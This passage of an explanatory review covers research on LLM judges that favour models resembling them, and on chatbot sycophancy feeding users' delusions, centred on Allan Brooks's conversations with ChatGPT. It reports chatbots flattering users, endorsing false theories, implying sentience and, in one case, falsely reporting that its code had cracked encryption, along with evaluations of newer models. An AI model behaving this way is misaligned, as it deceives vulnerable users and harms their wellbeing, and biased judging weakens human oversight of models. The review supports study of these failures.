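It isn't clear why better models share more errors. Perhaps they no longer make random mistakes, which differ between models, and are left with the ones that every model is prone to. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only where the key was wrong, and they would always give the same answer to those questions.

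### One model checking another

Tan and colleagues also used a second model to detect errors without asking it for its own answer. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier uses its internal activity to estimate whether the answer is wrong. If s₁ is the error score from a classifier on the first model's activity, and s₂ the score from the second's, the combined score is

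(1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

The researchers chose the weight λ that worked best on a separate set of answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, adding the second model raised the score for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

The second model may have helped mainly because it knew more. The researchers tried four different models as checkers of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, for which the first model's activity alone scored 0.825:

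| Second model | Second model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

At each size, a checker from the other model family helped slightly more than one from the first model's own family, but the checker's size mattered more. With Qwen2.5-72B as the checker, the combined score worked best when the first model was given no weight. The small checkers are better evidence that a different point of view helps, because each did worse alone than the first model but still improved the combined score. The method still needs a training set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

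More often, developers ask one model to grade another's answers. If the judge relies on its own beliefs, it will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It will also mark down a better model for correct answers that the judge would have gotten wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

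Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that resemble them, even if another company made them. Their measure of similarity works like the kappa used for psychiatrists' diagnoses:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 percent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 percent, so we would expect them to agree on about 65 percent. If they agree on 75 percent, their similarity is about 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not only their final choices.

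Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. This was partly because similar models were often more accurate, but the link remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 percent against 41 percent.

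In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They don't claim that a model's similarity to its judge causes the favouritism, because nobody knows how to reduce that similarity without also changing the model's capability.

### Fifty reassurances

A chatbot and its user can also agree without forming their views independently, because each responds to what the other has just written. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, which reprints a New York Times investigation, reconstructs one such case from the full transcript.

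In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. When he said that scientists seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, the chatbot called the idea "incredibly insightful". Over the next three weeks he and ChatGPT developed a theory that numbers can emerge and change over time. ChatGPT told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments, and that he might use it to build a levitation machine. He spent 300 hours on the conversation and wrote 90,000 words, while ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

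Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and each time it reassured him. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. When he asked for proof, it wrote programs to crack the encryption, made little progress, and then falsely reported success.

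ChatGPT also urged Brooks to warn security experts and government agencies. Only one person replied, a mathematician who asked for proof. The chatbot said the others were silent because the findings were so serious. This rescue hypothesis let Brooks take the silence as support for the theory.

If ChatGPT would have endorsed the theory at that point in the conversation whether or not it was true, its fifty reassurances were no evidence that it was true. Fifty reassurances from independent witnesses would be strong evidence, even if each witness were only slightly credible.

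*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations with chatbots that vary in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. It ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, with a simulated user who updated by Bayes' rule but didn't know that the chatbot was sycophantic. The user was more likely to become convinced of something false as the chatbot became more sycophantic. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. The simulation shows that someone can reach a delusional conclusion without reasoning badly, but it doesn't show that real users reason like this.

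### What Gemini said

Near the end of the three weeks, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether the theory could be a hallucination, and it replied firmly that the work was sound. He then described the theory to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it replied that the discoveries weren't real.

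A different model might not have helped Brooks. The reporters gave parts of his conversation with ChatGPT to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked each to write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the work and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

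Gemini's first answer was apparently different because Brooks had given it the whole theory at once, without the conversation that had made each step seem reasonable. The article doesn't report how ChatGPT would have responded to the same summary in a new conversation. Even a new conversation might not have been a fresh start, because ChatGPT could draw on his earlier chats.

Gemini based its answer only on Brooks's description of what he and ChatGPT had built, without checking the mathematics. It might have been just as sceptical of a real discovery that sounded equally unlikely. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, provided a better check on the theory. He found that it confused technical terms with the informal meanings of the same words, and its formulas and programs didn't persuade him.

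The people around Brooks weren't independent sources either. His best friend Louis told him he might be onto something, but Louis was reacting to screenshots of what ChatGPT had written. The experts' silence seems to have helped more. According to Michigan Public (2026), Brooks had begun to doubt before he turned to Gemini, because none of the experts had answered him.

His story later reached other users in the same position. Michigan Public describes a man called James, who still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the New York Times and recognised himself. CBS News describes another man who had spent six months and a lot of money on an idea ChatGPT had encouraged before he saw a television report about Brooks. Like Erickson's patient, who met another supposed Christ, these men had a chance to see their situation from outside.

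### How such accounts grow

Chat logs can show whether the pattern in Brooks's case recurs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of content. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78 percent of the time.

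More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by these labels. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or his ideas, and it sometimes explained away evidence against those ideas. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2 percent of its messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after messages of this kind. Such messages may keep people talking, or the people most attached to a chatbot may both write more and prompt more of them.

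These logs are a good source for how a false account develops, since they record both sides of the conversation as it happened. But they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because many of the users came from a support group, some had already appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Most reports of such cases involve ChatGPT, but in August 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, far more than its competitors.

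Clinical records have similar limits. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and colleagues, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot might have played a harmful role. They also cite Pierre and colleagues' case study of one person. Neither study shows how common such harm is among chatbot users, most of whom never see a psychiatrist.

It is also hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the illness. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes patients with emerging psychosis or mania who had used chatbots excessively, but cautions against inferring a cause from this. Someone becoming manic may sleep less and talk for longer, including to a chatbot, so the heavy use could be a result of the illness. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it. To find out, researchers would need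 to follow people from before they became ill and compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who used chatbots less.

Even in Brooks's case, where the transcript is complete, the clinicians disagreed. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use was significant, though Brooks said he had smoked cannabis for decades without any such problem. His therapist didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

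### Newer models in the same conversations

OpenAI told the New York Times that it was improving how ChatGPT detected distress, adding reminders to take breaks, and making its new model, GPT-5, less sycophantic. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told the newspaper that chatbots can have difficulty recognising that a long conversation has become absurd. She said that the company was training Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern about grandiose thoughts. Google referred the newspaper to a page warning that chatbots sometimes favour plausible text over accurate text.

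In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models do better, using 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 users who had experienced delusions. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and asked it for the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

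| Source of the replies | Share showing delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

GPT-4o's new replies were much better than the original ones, most of which also came from GPT-4o, because the researchers had deliberately chosen conversations that went wrong. The fairer comparison for GPT-5.4 is therefore GPT-4o's 50 percent, not the original 86 percent. GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement, but progress has not been steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Goel and colleagues' results are a reason to check the scores of OpenAI's models with a judge from another company.

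Longer conversations made some chatbot behaviour worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, replies to users with suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm 41 percent of the time, up from 30 percent. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often it had appeared in the chatbot's earlier replies.

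In another test, the two best models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, became more cautious as the conversation went on. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that researchers in New York and London invented a user called Lee, who believed that the world was a computer simulation, and tested five models at different points in conversations of up to 116 turns. The other three models, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, did badly. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 declined to present it as literally true and offered instead to help him write that his thoughts had felt overwhelming and that he had been questioning reality. The two tests used different models and conversations, so it isn't clear why length had opposite effects.

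Chatbots may also do better if something outside the conversation monitors the user. *AI Psychosis* (2026) had three models talk to simulated users based on people's Reddit histories. Delusional language escalated much less when a running score of that language guided the models' replies.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, studied when models detect that something is wrong. They sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The invented user in the messages was isolated and short of sleep, and moved from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some about AI. Four trained psychology students rated the replies.

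| Model | First day it treated the problem as clinical | Days on which it advised less or no contact with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | 0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant identified the problem early but kept offering its own help and never suggested that the user step away from the chatbot. A user who stays in the conversation still relies on the chatbot to judge his beliefs.

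Sterna and colleagues thought that Haiku 4.5 had treated the user as a patient too soon, on the third day, when his experiences were still mild. A chatbot that doubts its users this readily might mistake a true story for a delusion, as in the Martha Mitchell effect. The test can't show how a real person would respond to being told to stop, because the script sent the next message whatever the model had said.
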